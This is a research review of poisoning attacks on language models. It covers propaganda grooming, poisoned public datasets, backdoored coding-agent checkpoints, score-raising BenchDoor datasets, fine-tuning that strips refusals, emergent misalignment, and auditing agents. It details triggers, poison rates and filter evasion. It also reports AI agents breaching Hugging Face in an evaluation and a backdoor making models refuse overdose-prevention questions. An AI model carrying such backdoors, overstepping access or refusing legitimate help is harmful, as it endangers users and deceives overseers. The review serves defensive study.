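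Five of the 13 questions were NewsGuard's, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories and three concerned well-known claims that journalists had already debunked. The well-known claims produced no citations. All 34 came from narrow questions in the other two groups. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover, so a search finds little except the propaganda. They argue that successful grooming would have shown up across all kinds of question.

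This argument seems weaker than their conclusion. A model trained on the network's articles would also have trained on debunkings of the well-known claims, so it too would make most of its errors on obscure ones. The links the chatbots gave are better evidence of retrieval.

The false answers without links are harder to explain. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training, or gone along with the wording of the questions. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots are unlikely to have invented the claims, because several of them supported the same ones. A shared search result or a shared training source would explain that agreement equally well. They call the study preliminary, which is fair because its 416 answers cover only 13 questions.

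More recent checks had similar results. The German broadcaster NDR found that the German-language Pravda site had published over 800,000 articles in three years. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the chatbots NDR tested cited the network in only two of 30 queries. In July 2026, the think tank Demos published a larger study of a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported or amplified the outlet's claims, and 52% refuted them outright. The one-in-six share is much worse than the 5% of the year before, though the questions, models and outlet were all different. Demos drew particular attention to what it calls "RAG poisoning". In RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), a model looks up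 documents before answering.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, the chatbots must have found the page through search, because 24 hours is far too short for a new pretraining run.

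None of these audits mentions repeating its questions with search switched off. A stronger test would also compare a model whose training data ends before the false story appeared with one whose data ends after it. DFRLab found Russian influence material in Common Crawl's archive, so it is available for training, but developers may filter it out, or it may be too rare to change a model's answers.

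At least one developer has taken precautions against planted claims. For TildeOpen, an open multilingual model, it removed every domain under EU sanctions from the training data, including the Pravda network, and then filtered the remaining Russian text by topic. The topic filter makes sense because blocking the network's domains removes only its copies of articles, which may also appear on the sites and channels it copied them from. *TildeOpen LLM* doesn't report how the model would have answered without this filtering, so it doesn't show how large the threat was.

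### Poison Fountain and Nightshade

Some people poison data as a protest. Poison Fountain began in January 2026 by asking website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to false or harmful text. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes its anonymous organisers as people who work on AI and want to weaken AI models and draw attention to the models' vulnerability. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes The Register, whose source worked for one of the big US technology companies.

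The 250-document experiments inspired the organisers of Poison Fountain but don't support their plan very well. Those experiments planted a backdoor, whereas Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general. Work by Halder and colleagues suggests that the poison rate probably matters a good deal for that kind of damage.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured only what got through filters, which varied widely between the pipelines they reproduced. They didn't train a model on what remained.

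Nightshade is the equivalent for pictures. Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released it in 2024 for artists whose work AI companies had scraped without permission. It alters a picture in ways that people hardly notice but that lead an image generator to learn the wrong thing from it. A generator that trains on enough altered pictures of dogs may start to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could make Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 generator, draw one concept wrongly.

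Those tests are now dated, and the team ran them on its own copies of the model. In 2025, another group presented LightShed, a program that detects Nightshade's changes and largely removes them. A developer who uses a similar program can still train on the pictures.

No published evidence appears to show that the Pravda network, Poison Fountain or Nightshade has altered the weights of a deployed model. The audits show that chatbots repeat planted claims, but their strongest evidence is for retrieval rather than training. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that the campaigns failed. The largest developers don't publish their training data, so an outsider would struggle to trace a false answer back to it, and a developer who found such a case would have little reason to announce it.

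### Protest and harm to others

The case for poisoning as a protest is that crawlers burden other people, and that a company that takes data without asking has no right to complain about its quality. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes websites that receive so many requests from AI crawlers that the traffic sometimes amounts to an attack. When a site blocks one crawler, another arrives. Iocaine, a free program, feeds the crawlers endless nonsense so that scraping stops being worth the money. Nightshade's designers similarly want to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that companies would rather pay the artists. They present the tool as a last resort against crawlers that ignore a site's request to stay away.

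The objection is that poisoning hurts people other than the company. If the poison works, the wrong answers go to patients, students or programmers who never scraped anything. The burden also falls unevenly on developers. A large company can pay for better filters or licensed data, while a university group that relies on Common Crawl may have neither, even if it has respected every site's wishes.

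The strength of the objection depends on what the protesters publish. Iocaine's nonsense is unlikely to mislead anyone seeking medical advice, and Nightshade mostly spoils pictures. Poison Fountain's pages are fluent but wrong, so they are more likely to mislead a reader if a model repeats them. Its organisers also can't control who trains on the text, because a crawler's operator may pass the pages on to people the protest doesn't target.

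## Poisoned datasets on public sharing sites

Someone who poisons web pages needs a crawler to collect them and filters to keep them. Publishing a ready-made fine-tuning dataset avoids both problems, because developers who want it download all of it. Anyone with an account can upload one to Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models and datasets.

### What developers check

Suppose a small company wants a model that can fix bugs in its software. Writing a few thousand worked examples would take months, so an engineer searches Hugging Face instead. She finds a dataset with a suitable description, a permissive licence and many downloads, and loads it with one line of code. She removes duplicates, converts the examples to her model's chat format, fine-tunes the model, and keeps the dataset if the model's benchmark score goes up.

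These are sensible checks, but a backdoor could easily pass all of them. Even if she also read 50 of the 10,000 examples, she would probably miss a rule that applies to one example in a hundred. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a downloaded dataset developers read.

The attacker may not need to build a reputation either. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, which describes the software company's tests on AI agents, suggests that an attacker could add poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers already trust.

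An integrity check doesn't help here, since the uploader may be the attacker and the poison may have been in the file from the start. Documentation is also limited. The survey *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that it makes a dataset more transparent but doesn't establish that a model trained on it will behave safely.

### Instruction tuning in 2023 and 2024

Wan, Wallace, Shen and Klein studied this route in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many different tasks, each written as an instruction with a good response. Developers often assemble the training data from other people's datasets. Wu, Hong and colleagues summarise this line of work in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), writing that poisoned instructions could make a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger was present.

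A year later, *Assessing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to three code-writing models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2. Its backdoor attack used 81 poisoned examples, 0.5% of the instruction dataset, to make the models put malicious code into otherwise harmless programs.

Both studies are now dated. Their models wrote text or code for a person to use, and that person had a chance to notice something wrong before running it, whereas a coding agent runs commands itself.

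### Microsoft's research on coding agents

*Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each make malicious code run on a victim's machine. People share checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, on the same sites as datasets.

An attacker who publishes a dataset controls only the examples, while the developer chooses the model, the training settings and what other data to add. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint does all the training and can test the backdoor before release.

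*Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with the post, measures the checkpoint attack. In this study, the attackers fine-tune a model, publish it and then have no further control over it. The team trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, open models small enough to run on ordinary hardware, on about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks and poisoned versions of some of them. The trigger appeared in text that the agent read while working, such as a project file. The agent responded by issuing a harmful command, which the surrounding software then ran.

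For the main test, the team put the trigger into five real open-source projects and gave the agents harmless tasks in them. The table shows how often the harmful command ran and had its intended effect. The poison rate is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

| Planted action | 4 billion weights, 25% poison | 4 billion, 50% | 9 billion, 25% | 9 billion, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the project's files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
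| Leak the user's commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Open remote access to the machine | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

On unseen tasks of the same kind as the training data, the rates were between 86% and 100% even at the lower poison rate. The agents had therefore learned the backdoor from the smaller amount of poison but often didn't apply it in unfamiliar projects. Without the trigger, they issued the harmful command in 5% of trials in one of the 12 combinations and never in the other 11.

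The two poison rates correspond to roughly 600 and 1,200 poisoned examples. This is fairly consistent with the poison counts in *SilentCall*, which also planted a hidden action in an agent. But the number of poisoned examples and the poison rate rose together in the Microsoft experiments, so it isn't possible to tell from them which one mattered.

The attack's success also depended on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. The team had created the poisoned examples with Anthropic's Claude Code, and the leaking backdoor worked best there, in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. (The models were still Qwen, since these harnesses can run other companies' models.) In Pi, an open-source harness, the rates were 74% and 77%. In OpenAI's Codex, where the agent must write commands in a different form, they were 37% and 63%.

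The team could also restrict a backdoor to one harness. It then worked in 62.8% and 95.0% of trials in Claude Code and in no trials in Pi. A tester who knew the exact trigger but used another harness would not find the backdoor.

### Whether the same poison would work in a dataset

These success rates apply to a poisoned checkpoint, and the attack would probably be harder for someone publishing a dataset. The models in *Kerkoporta* write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned examples included reasoning that openly acknowledged the trigger. When the team removed those acknowledgements, the success rate in the unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0.0% for the larger one. Someone who downloads a checkpoint never sees its training examples, but in a public dataset anyone could read or search for the reasoning that reveals the trigger.

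The poisoned fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary work. The smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. The attackers reversed this with a short round of reinforcement learning, which raised the score to 35.6%. The larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix, fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% after reinforcement learning, although excluding runs that hit the time limit removes most of the gap.

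A dataset publisher can't make this repair, because the developer does the training. An engineer who sees her model lose five or seven points will probably try another dataset. But she might not suspect an attack, because small coding models can also lose about five points when fine-tuned on clean data.

### What Microsoft recommends

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports advice that Microsoft gave with a different study, Lazarus, in which researchers planted a backdoor without any training by directly editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the base model it supposedly comes from, because legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while this kind of edit makes large changes in a few places.

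That comparison seems much less useful against poisoned data. Ordinary fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset introduces the backdoor, so the changes that create it are presumably mixed in with the legitimate ones.

The rest of the advice applies however the backdoor got in. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in a sandbox (an isolated environment), restricting outbound network traffic and, as Hu and colleagues also suggested, having a person approve risky actions. An agent in a sandbox that holds only a copy of a project can't destroy the original, and blocking connections to unknown servers makes it harder for the agent to leak data. But approving every command is tedious, and people who use coding agents to save time may well turn off the approval requirement.

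### Ten examples for under $100

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed that a small attack of this kind can be cheap. According to Digital Trends, which drew on reporting by The Register, she first fine-tuned an open model to change its JavaScript coding conventions, and the model used the new conventions even when she told it not to. She then tried a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably produced code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

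This was a demonstration by one researcher, and it is hard to compare with the larger studies. Digital Trends does not report the attack success rate, the dataset size or how often the model wrote the same flaw before the poisoning. That last figure matters because ordinary models write insecure code too. The ten examples used here are far fewer than the 81 from 2024 or the hundreds in *Kerkoporta*. Ten may have been enough because a careless way of writing code is easier to teach than a particular command, or because the dataset was so small that the model trained on the same examples many times.

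Paxton-Fear also did the fine-tuning herself, so her result shows that a person with little money can produce a poisoned model, but not necessarily that ten examples in a stranger's large dataset would have the same effect. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones, whereas the two model sizes in *Kerkoporta* showed no consistent difference.

### BenchDoor and datasets that raise scores

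A dataset that lowers a model's scores won't attract many users, so an attacker would prefer one that raises them. Wu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a family of attacks they call BenchDoor. They require the fine-tuned model to have a high attack success rate on triggered inputs that weren't in its training data, and they also require

score of fine-tuned model − score of original model > 0

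on a benchmark that the developer cares about.

In the simplest version, the attacker supplies only the training data and doesn't alter the benchmark. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, small models from 2024 and 2025, for three tasks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and the backdoor made the model choose the first option whenever the options had a certain format. TweetEval asks whether a tweet is positive or negative, and the backdoor made the model call tweets about AI negative. FalseReject tests whether a model answers harmless requests that it might mistake for dangerous ones, and the backdoor made the model refuse questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses. The poison rates are shares of examples.

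| Benchmark | Poison rate | Model | Score before | Score after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5% | Qwen | 61.3% | 63.6% | 95.8% |
| MMLU | 5% | Gemma | 55.5% | 59.1% | 100% |
| TweetEval | 10% | Qwen | 56.5% | 73.8% | 99.7% |
| TweetEval | 10% | Gemma | 52.0% | 72.6% | 100% |
| FalseReject | 2% | Qwen | 53.0% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| FalseReject | 2% | Gemma | 50.2% | 86.6% | 99.7% |

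The FalseReject result is the most worrying. A developer would see Qwen's score for answering harmless requests rise from 53% to 90% and conclude that the model had become more helpful, but it would now refuse about nine in ten requests for advice on preventing an overdose or recovering from self-harm.

The gains presumably come from the honest examples, which make up at least 90% of each dataset and teach the task. A clean dataset of the same kind would probably raise the scores about as much, so a developer who could choose either would have no particular reason to pick the poisoned one. The results show that a dataset can still be useful with a little poison in it, and that a better score is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

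An attacker who also publishes the benchmark can make the gains much larger. Wu and colleagues planted the same cue in the training examples and the test questions, so the model learned a shortcut to the right answers. Scores on MMLU and TweetEval rose above 99%, and across the three tasks the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs. A near-perfect score from a model with 3 billion weights should make a developer suspicious, but an attacker could presumably settle for a smaller gain.

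The team also considered developers who train on a benchmark's test questions, which they aren't supposed to do. Some have a language model write new examples based on the questions, then delete any that look too similar to the originals. Even then, poison in the test questions produced attack success rates of at least 90%.

Whether a trigger survived this rewriting depended on its type. Three language models removed every trigger made of rare words and nearly all of those made of invisible characters. In more than 99% of examples, they kept a trigger based on the topic or on the format of the options. Graf and colleagues found much the same for web pages, where rewriting usually destroyed fixed strings but preserved claims.

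### Two filters that looked at the wrong end

Wu and colleagues tested two existing filters on their poisoned examples. One flags text that a language model predicts poorly, on the assumption that triggers look odd. The poisoned inputs were easier to predict than the clean ones, so when the filter was set to flag at most 5% of the clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in MMLU and none in the other two datasets.

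The other filter, from Wan and colleagues, flags examples when a partly trained model still predicts their recorded answers badly. It failed for a similar reason. After two passes through the data, the model had learned the planted answers better than the clean ones. In two of the three datasets, the filter ranked practically every poisoned example as less suspicious than every clean one.

Flagging the easiest examples would have separated the two groups almost perfectly here, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction might work. But a developer who doesn't know what the poison looks like can't tell in advance whether to remove the easiest or the hardest examples, and removing the easiest ones from a real dataset would also discard many clean examples.

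The team ran each configuration only once, and only on small models. The attack was much weaker with DPO, where success never exceeded 30%. The team also didn't test whether developers would adopt the datasets, which may depend on the publisher's reputation and the price as well as the scores.

### Datasets that run code

A downloaded dataset can also do harm before training starts. Some datasets come with a program that fetches or unpacks the data, and some file formats can contain instructions that the loading software runs. If the publisher is malicious, loading the dataset can run the publisher's code with the developer's permissions.

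This is an ordinary software attack, not data poisoning. The harmful code runs on the developer's computer and can do damage even if nobody trains on the data. Microsoft made the same distinction for model files in February 2026, separating malicious code that runs when someone loads the file from behaviour the model has learned. Loading a dataset as plain text in a sandbox, without running any program that comes with it, should stop most malicious code but leaves every poisoned example in place.

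In July 2026, attackers used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own AI agents, which had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face reported no tampering with public models or datasets, so the breach isn't a known case of training-data poisoning.

An intruder who can alter files on a sharing site could poison popular datasets that developers already download, without having to persuade anyone to try a new one. An integrity check would help if the developer had recorded the hash before the break-in and kept it somewhere other than the site.

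## Fine-tuning files uploaded by customers

Companies that keep their model weights secret offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains a private copy of its model on them, and the customer uses that copy over the internet without receiving the weights. The provider can inspect both the file and the finished model before anyone uses it, whereas an engineer who fine-tunes an open model on a downloaded dataset decides for herself what to check. OpenAI launched its service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it.

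### From upload to deployment

The customer first writes a file with one example per line. Each example is a short conversation that ends with the answer the model should learn to give. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. It suggests taking examples from historical records, experts or logs of real use, or recording a larger model's answers.

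The provider then checks the file. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, its Foundry service confirms that the file has the right format and is smaller than 512 MB. The service also checks for harmful content. If it finds any above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails this way.

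Training comes next. The customer picks a model and perhaps a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of this step as

minimise over Δθ: −Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the original weights, Δθ is the change to them, and *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are the standing instructions, the user's message and the desired answer in example *i*. The program searches for the change that maximises the probability of the uploaded answers. The formula does not reward the model for keeping its other behaviour, including its refusals.

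Microsoft trains with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computation than adjusting every weight. LoRA leaves each large table of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the smallest version, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers.

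Finally, the provider tests the fine-tuned model. OpenAI checks the model's behaviour in 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft also tests for harmful answers before it makes a model available. A model that passes gets its own name, and the customer can use it like any other model.

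### Malicious and honest customers

A customer who uploads a malicious fine-tuning file changes only their own copy of the provider's model, so this attack is much narrower than poisoning a web corpus. The customer may want help that the original model refuses to give, or may build the altered copy into a product that other people use.

A customer can upload a poisoned file without knowing it. The examples might come from a poisoned public dataset, a dishonest contractor, or chat logs. If a customer trains its support assistant on old chats, anyone who chatted with it has written some of the training data. In these cases, the victims are the customer and its users, and the provider has no dealings with the person who planted the poison.

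The provider's checks are more useful to honest customers, who will use the failure message to repair the file, though a malicious customer can use the same message to work out what to change. Honest customers also tend to trust the provider too much. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot for high-school students whose developer relies on the original model's safety training and doesn't notice that fine-tuning has weakened it.

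### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran their experiments on two models that are now old, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the team compared the ratings before and after fine-tuning.

They first fine-tuned the models on 10 to 100 openly harmful requests, paired with answers that complied. This removed most of the refusals from both models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the training. The model then complied with nearly any harmful request, including kinds that weren't in the file. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to teach the refusals.

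Microsoft tells customers in its guide that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's answers. That is probably sound advice for teaching a model a law firm's style, but it was wrong about refusals in 2023, perhaps because a model that can already answer harmful requests only has to stop refusing them. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned examples in a fine-tuning file mattered far more than their share of the file.

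Ten examples that taught the model to put obedience first, without explicitly toxic content, worked about as well. The team also fine-tuned on ordinary public datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers. This weakened refusals too, but less.

Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the effect of ordinary data. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something else. The other is that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so training on a file in which the assistant always does as it's told makes the model more compliant. Forgetting should weaken refusals whatever the new data teaches, whereas the second explanation applies only when the data is full of helpful answers. The datasets were full of such answers, so the experiments fit both explanations.

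Later models had the same weakness. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, October 2025) reported eight attacks through OpenAI's service on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All eight got past the existing checks and produced models that gave harmful answers, at least to someone who knew how to ask.

### Emergent misalignment

In the attacks on refusals, the model learns roughly what the file teaches, but Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas the file doesn't cover. They fine-tuned models on programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the result, the models became broadly misaligned on open-ended questions unrelated to code, about power, harm and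 social views. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

It differs from a loss of refusals. The 2026 journal version of the study emphasises that a model can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to broader questions. A provider that tests a model only by counting its refusals of harmful requests could therefore miss the problem.

The most informative control dataset also contained insecure code, but presented it as educational. Models trained on it didn't become broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone isn't enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on what kind of assistant would give such an answer. An assistant that slips a security hole into a stranger's program is behaving badly, unlike a teacher who demonstrates one. Training on another version of the data, in which the assistant wrote insecure code only when a trigger was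 present, produced a backdoor that general safety tests didn't reveal.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and in open models of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They also produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest change LoRA can make. A change this small more likely strengthens something the model already contained, such as an idea of how a malicious character talks, than stores many separate bad opinions. Egler and colleagues also describe the result as an "evil model persona".

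In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause by recording models' activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer, before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes in activations for the test questions overlapped moderately to strongly with those for the training examples. Fine-tuning on one narrow subject had apparently moved the model in a similar direction on unrelated subjects, which fits the idea of a shared character.

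The misalignment also varies by question, with some getting much worse answers than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which ones, so the pattern depends on the starting model as well as the fine-tuning data. Neither result proves the persona account, since many kinds of shared internal change would produce the same measurements.

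They also varied the learning schedule, hoping to find a version of the model that had learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong example. Soligo and colleagues (2026) instead added a penalty to the training goal, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predictions has moved from another:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log[*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

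The divergence is zero when *P* and *Q* are the same and grows as they differ more. A penalty of this kind can discourage changes in the model's answers outside the narrow task. It is promising for providers because they control the training program, but they would have to decide which changes a customer is entitled to make.

An honest customer could conceivably cause emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on years of unreviewed code. That seems less likely than the experiments might suggest, because their training files consisted of flawed code, and even a careless company's code is mostly harmless.

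### Moderation, safety data and probes

The simplest defence is to have a classifier read each uploaded example and reject the harmful ones. This stops the cruder attacks, such as a file of ten openly harmful answers. Qi and colleagues expected attackers to respond with files in which no single example looks harmful, and all eight attacks that Egler and colleagues collected used such files. Moderation is still worth having because it is cheap to run and also catches careless customers, but it can't be the only check.

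A provider can also mix its own safety examples, typically harmful requests paired with refusals, into every fine-tuning job. The model is then trained to keep giving these answers while it learns from the customer's file. The provider doesn't have to identify malicious customers, and the method also helps honest customers whose ordinary data would have weakened the refusals.

Safety examples help less against backdoors. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by fine-tuning on files that also contained refusals, and it still worked. A provider who adds more refusals without knowing the trigger may help to hide the backdoor. It is also unclear whether extra refusals would prevent emergent misalignment, which can occur in models that still refuse harmful requests.

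Some malicious files contain encoded text that a moderator can't read. Egler and colleagues cite work by Youstra that defends against such files with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input instead of its words. If the fine-tuned model has learned the encoding, a probe may detect the harmful subject from its activations even though the text looks meaningless. Running a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a provider has, but this defense addresses only one type of attack.

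### An agent that audits the job

Egler and colleagues wanted a detector that didn't depend on knowing the type of attack. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 the customer's file and access to both the original and fine-tuned models, and asked it to investigate. It could read single examples, get a summary of the whole file, question both models, run the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues had written, and write small programs. It could also adapt the 330 requests to what it found in the file, which was important because several of the poisoned models looked fairly safe until someone asked in the way the attacker had planned. The audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10.

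The test set had 13 fine-tuned models. Eight came from attacks in earlier papers and five were benign, including models trained on Alpaca, the Kashmiri language and the educational insecure code. The team audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits. The table gives the share of attacks the agent detected at thresholds that allowed a given rate of false alarms on the benign models.

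| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 330 requests, unadapted | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading examples from the file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading examples and asking questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Reading, questions and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus the summary and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

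Asking questions was nearly useless when the agent couldn't see the file. The agent used the file to decide what to try, and the summary helped it find a small amount of harmful data in a large, otherwise harmless file. With all the tools, it caught each of the eight attacks in at least some audits. It did worst on a harmless-looking file of numbers generated by a misaligned model.

More tools didn't always help, because they also raised the scores of benign models. With the full set, the detection rate fell from 56.2% to 6.2% when the team allowed no false alarms. Some of these alarms were reasonable. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request, and Qi and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning on Alpaca can weaken refusals. Whether an alarm about such a model counts as false depends on whether the provider wants to find malicious customers or unsafe models.

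The headline figure should be treated with some caution. It comes from the best of nine combinations of tools, which the team identified after seeing the results. The 1% false-alarm rate reflects a single alarm in 100 audits of benign models. By the usual exact method, that result is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, and even this range is too narrow because the audits covered only five models. The detection rate weights the eight attacks equally, whereas a real attacker would prefer one that the agent usually misses. Egler and colleagues say that attackers could still evade the agent frequently.

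### Ten malicious jobs among 10,000

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of them malicious. At the measured rates, the agent would sort them roughly as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5.6 | 4.4 | 10 |
| Honest | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 105.5 | 9,894.5 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged job is malicious is

(0.001 × 0.562) / (0.001 × 0.562 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 5.3%

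or about one in 19. Honest jobs are so much more common that even a 1% error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

If the provider blocked every flagged job automatically, it would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop five or six malicious ones, and four or five would still get through. That seems a bad tradeoff for a business. The agent is much better at choosing which jobs a person should review. A reviewer would read 106 files instead of 10,000, and a flagged file would be about 53 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random.

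The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which has the weakest evidence of the figures used. At a rate of 0.03%, the provider would get about three false alarms, and most flagged jobs would be malicious. At 5.4%, it would get about 540 false alarms, and only one in a hundred flagged jobs would be malicious.

Egler and colleagues also tried a second agent that reviews ten separate audits of the same job and can investigate further. It detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms using only the file and questions to the models, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. Running this process on all 10,000 jobs would take 110,000 audits. A provider could instead run a single audit on every job and use the second agent only on the hundred or so that the audit flags, though each stage would miss some attacks.

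### OpenAI's closure of the service

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that much of this research depended on. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. From 2 July, neither could those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days create new jobs. The remaining customers can do so until 6 January 2027.

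Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which will be soon for many customers. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, along with all models fine-tuned from them. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day can expect to use the resulting model for about a week.

OpenAI says it is closing the service because customers need fine-tuning less. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email to developers in which OpenAI wrote that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". This explanation is quite plausible, and OpenAI did not cite attacks as a reason. On a developer forum, in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one user guessed that OpenAI was short of computing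 power. The closure removes this route of attack for OpenAI's own service.

### Where customers can still upload files

In mid-2026, Microsoft's Foundry still offered fine-tuning of several OpenAI models and of open models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-32B. For some of them, customers can upload preference pairs for DPO as well as example answers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, says existing customers can use fine-tuned copies of those two models until 31 March 2027, and copies of GPT-4.1 for a year after Microsoft stops training them. So some fine-tuned OpenAI models will still be available after OpenAI's own service ends. In May 2026, Sawers also listed Google's Vertex AI for fine-tuning Gemini and Amazon Bedrock for fine-tuning Claude.

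Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open model themselves, and then no provider checks the training file or the resulting model. This is an obvious alternative for someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse. A provider's checks matter most when its model is considerably more capable than the open ones.

Foundry also offers reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores the model's answers. The grader can be a language model with instructions from the customer, and Microsoft (2026) added three versions of GPT-4.1 as graders in April. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* lists o4-mini as open to customers and GPT-5 as open by invitation only. According to users on the forum, o4-mini was the only model OpenAI offered for this method, and OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026.

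A supervised fine-tuning file contains the answers the model will learn, so a classifier can read them. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes the answers during training and a grader scores them, so the provider would have to examine the grader's instructions or the answers it rewards. An honest customer could also write a careless grader that rewards confident answers over correct ones. Egler and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their detection rates don't measure how well the agent would judge a grader.

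## Poisoned preference comparisons

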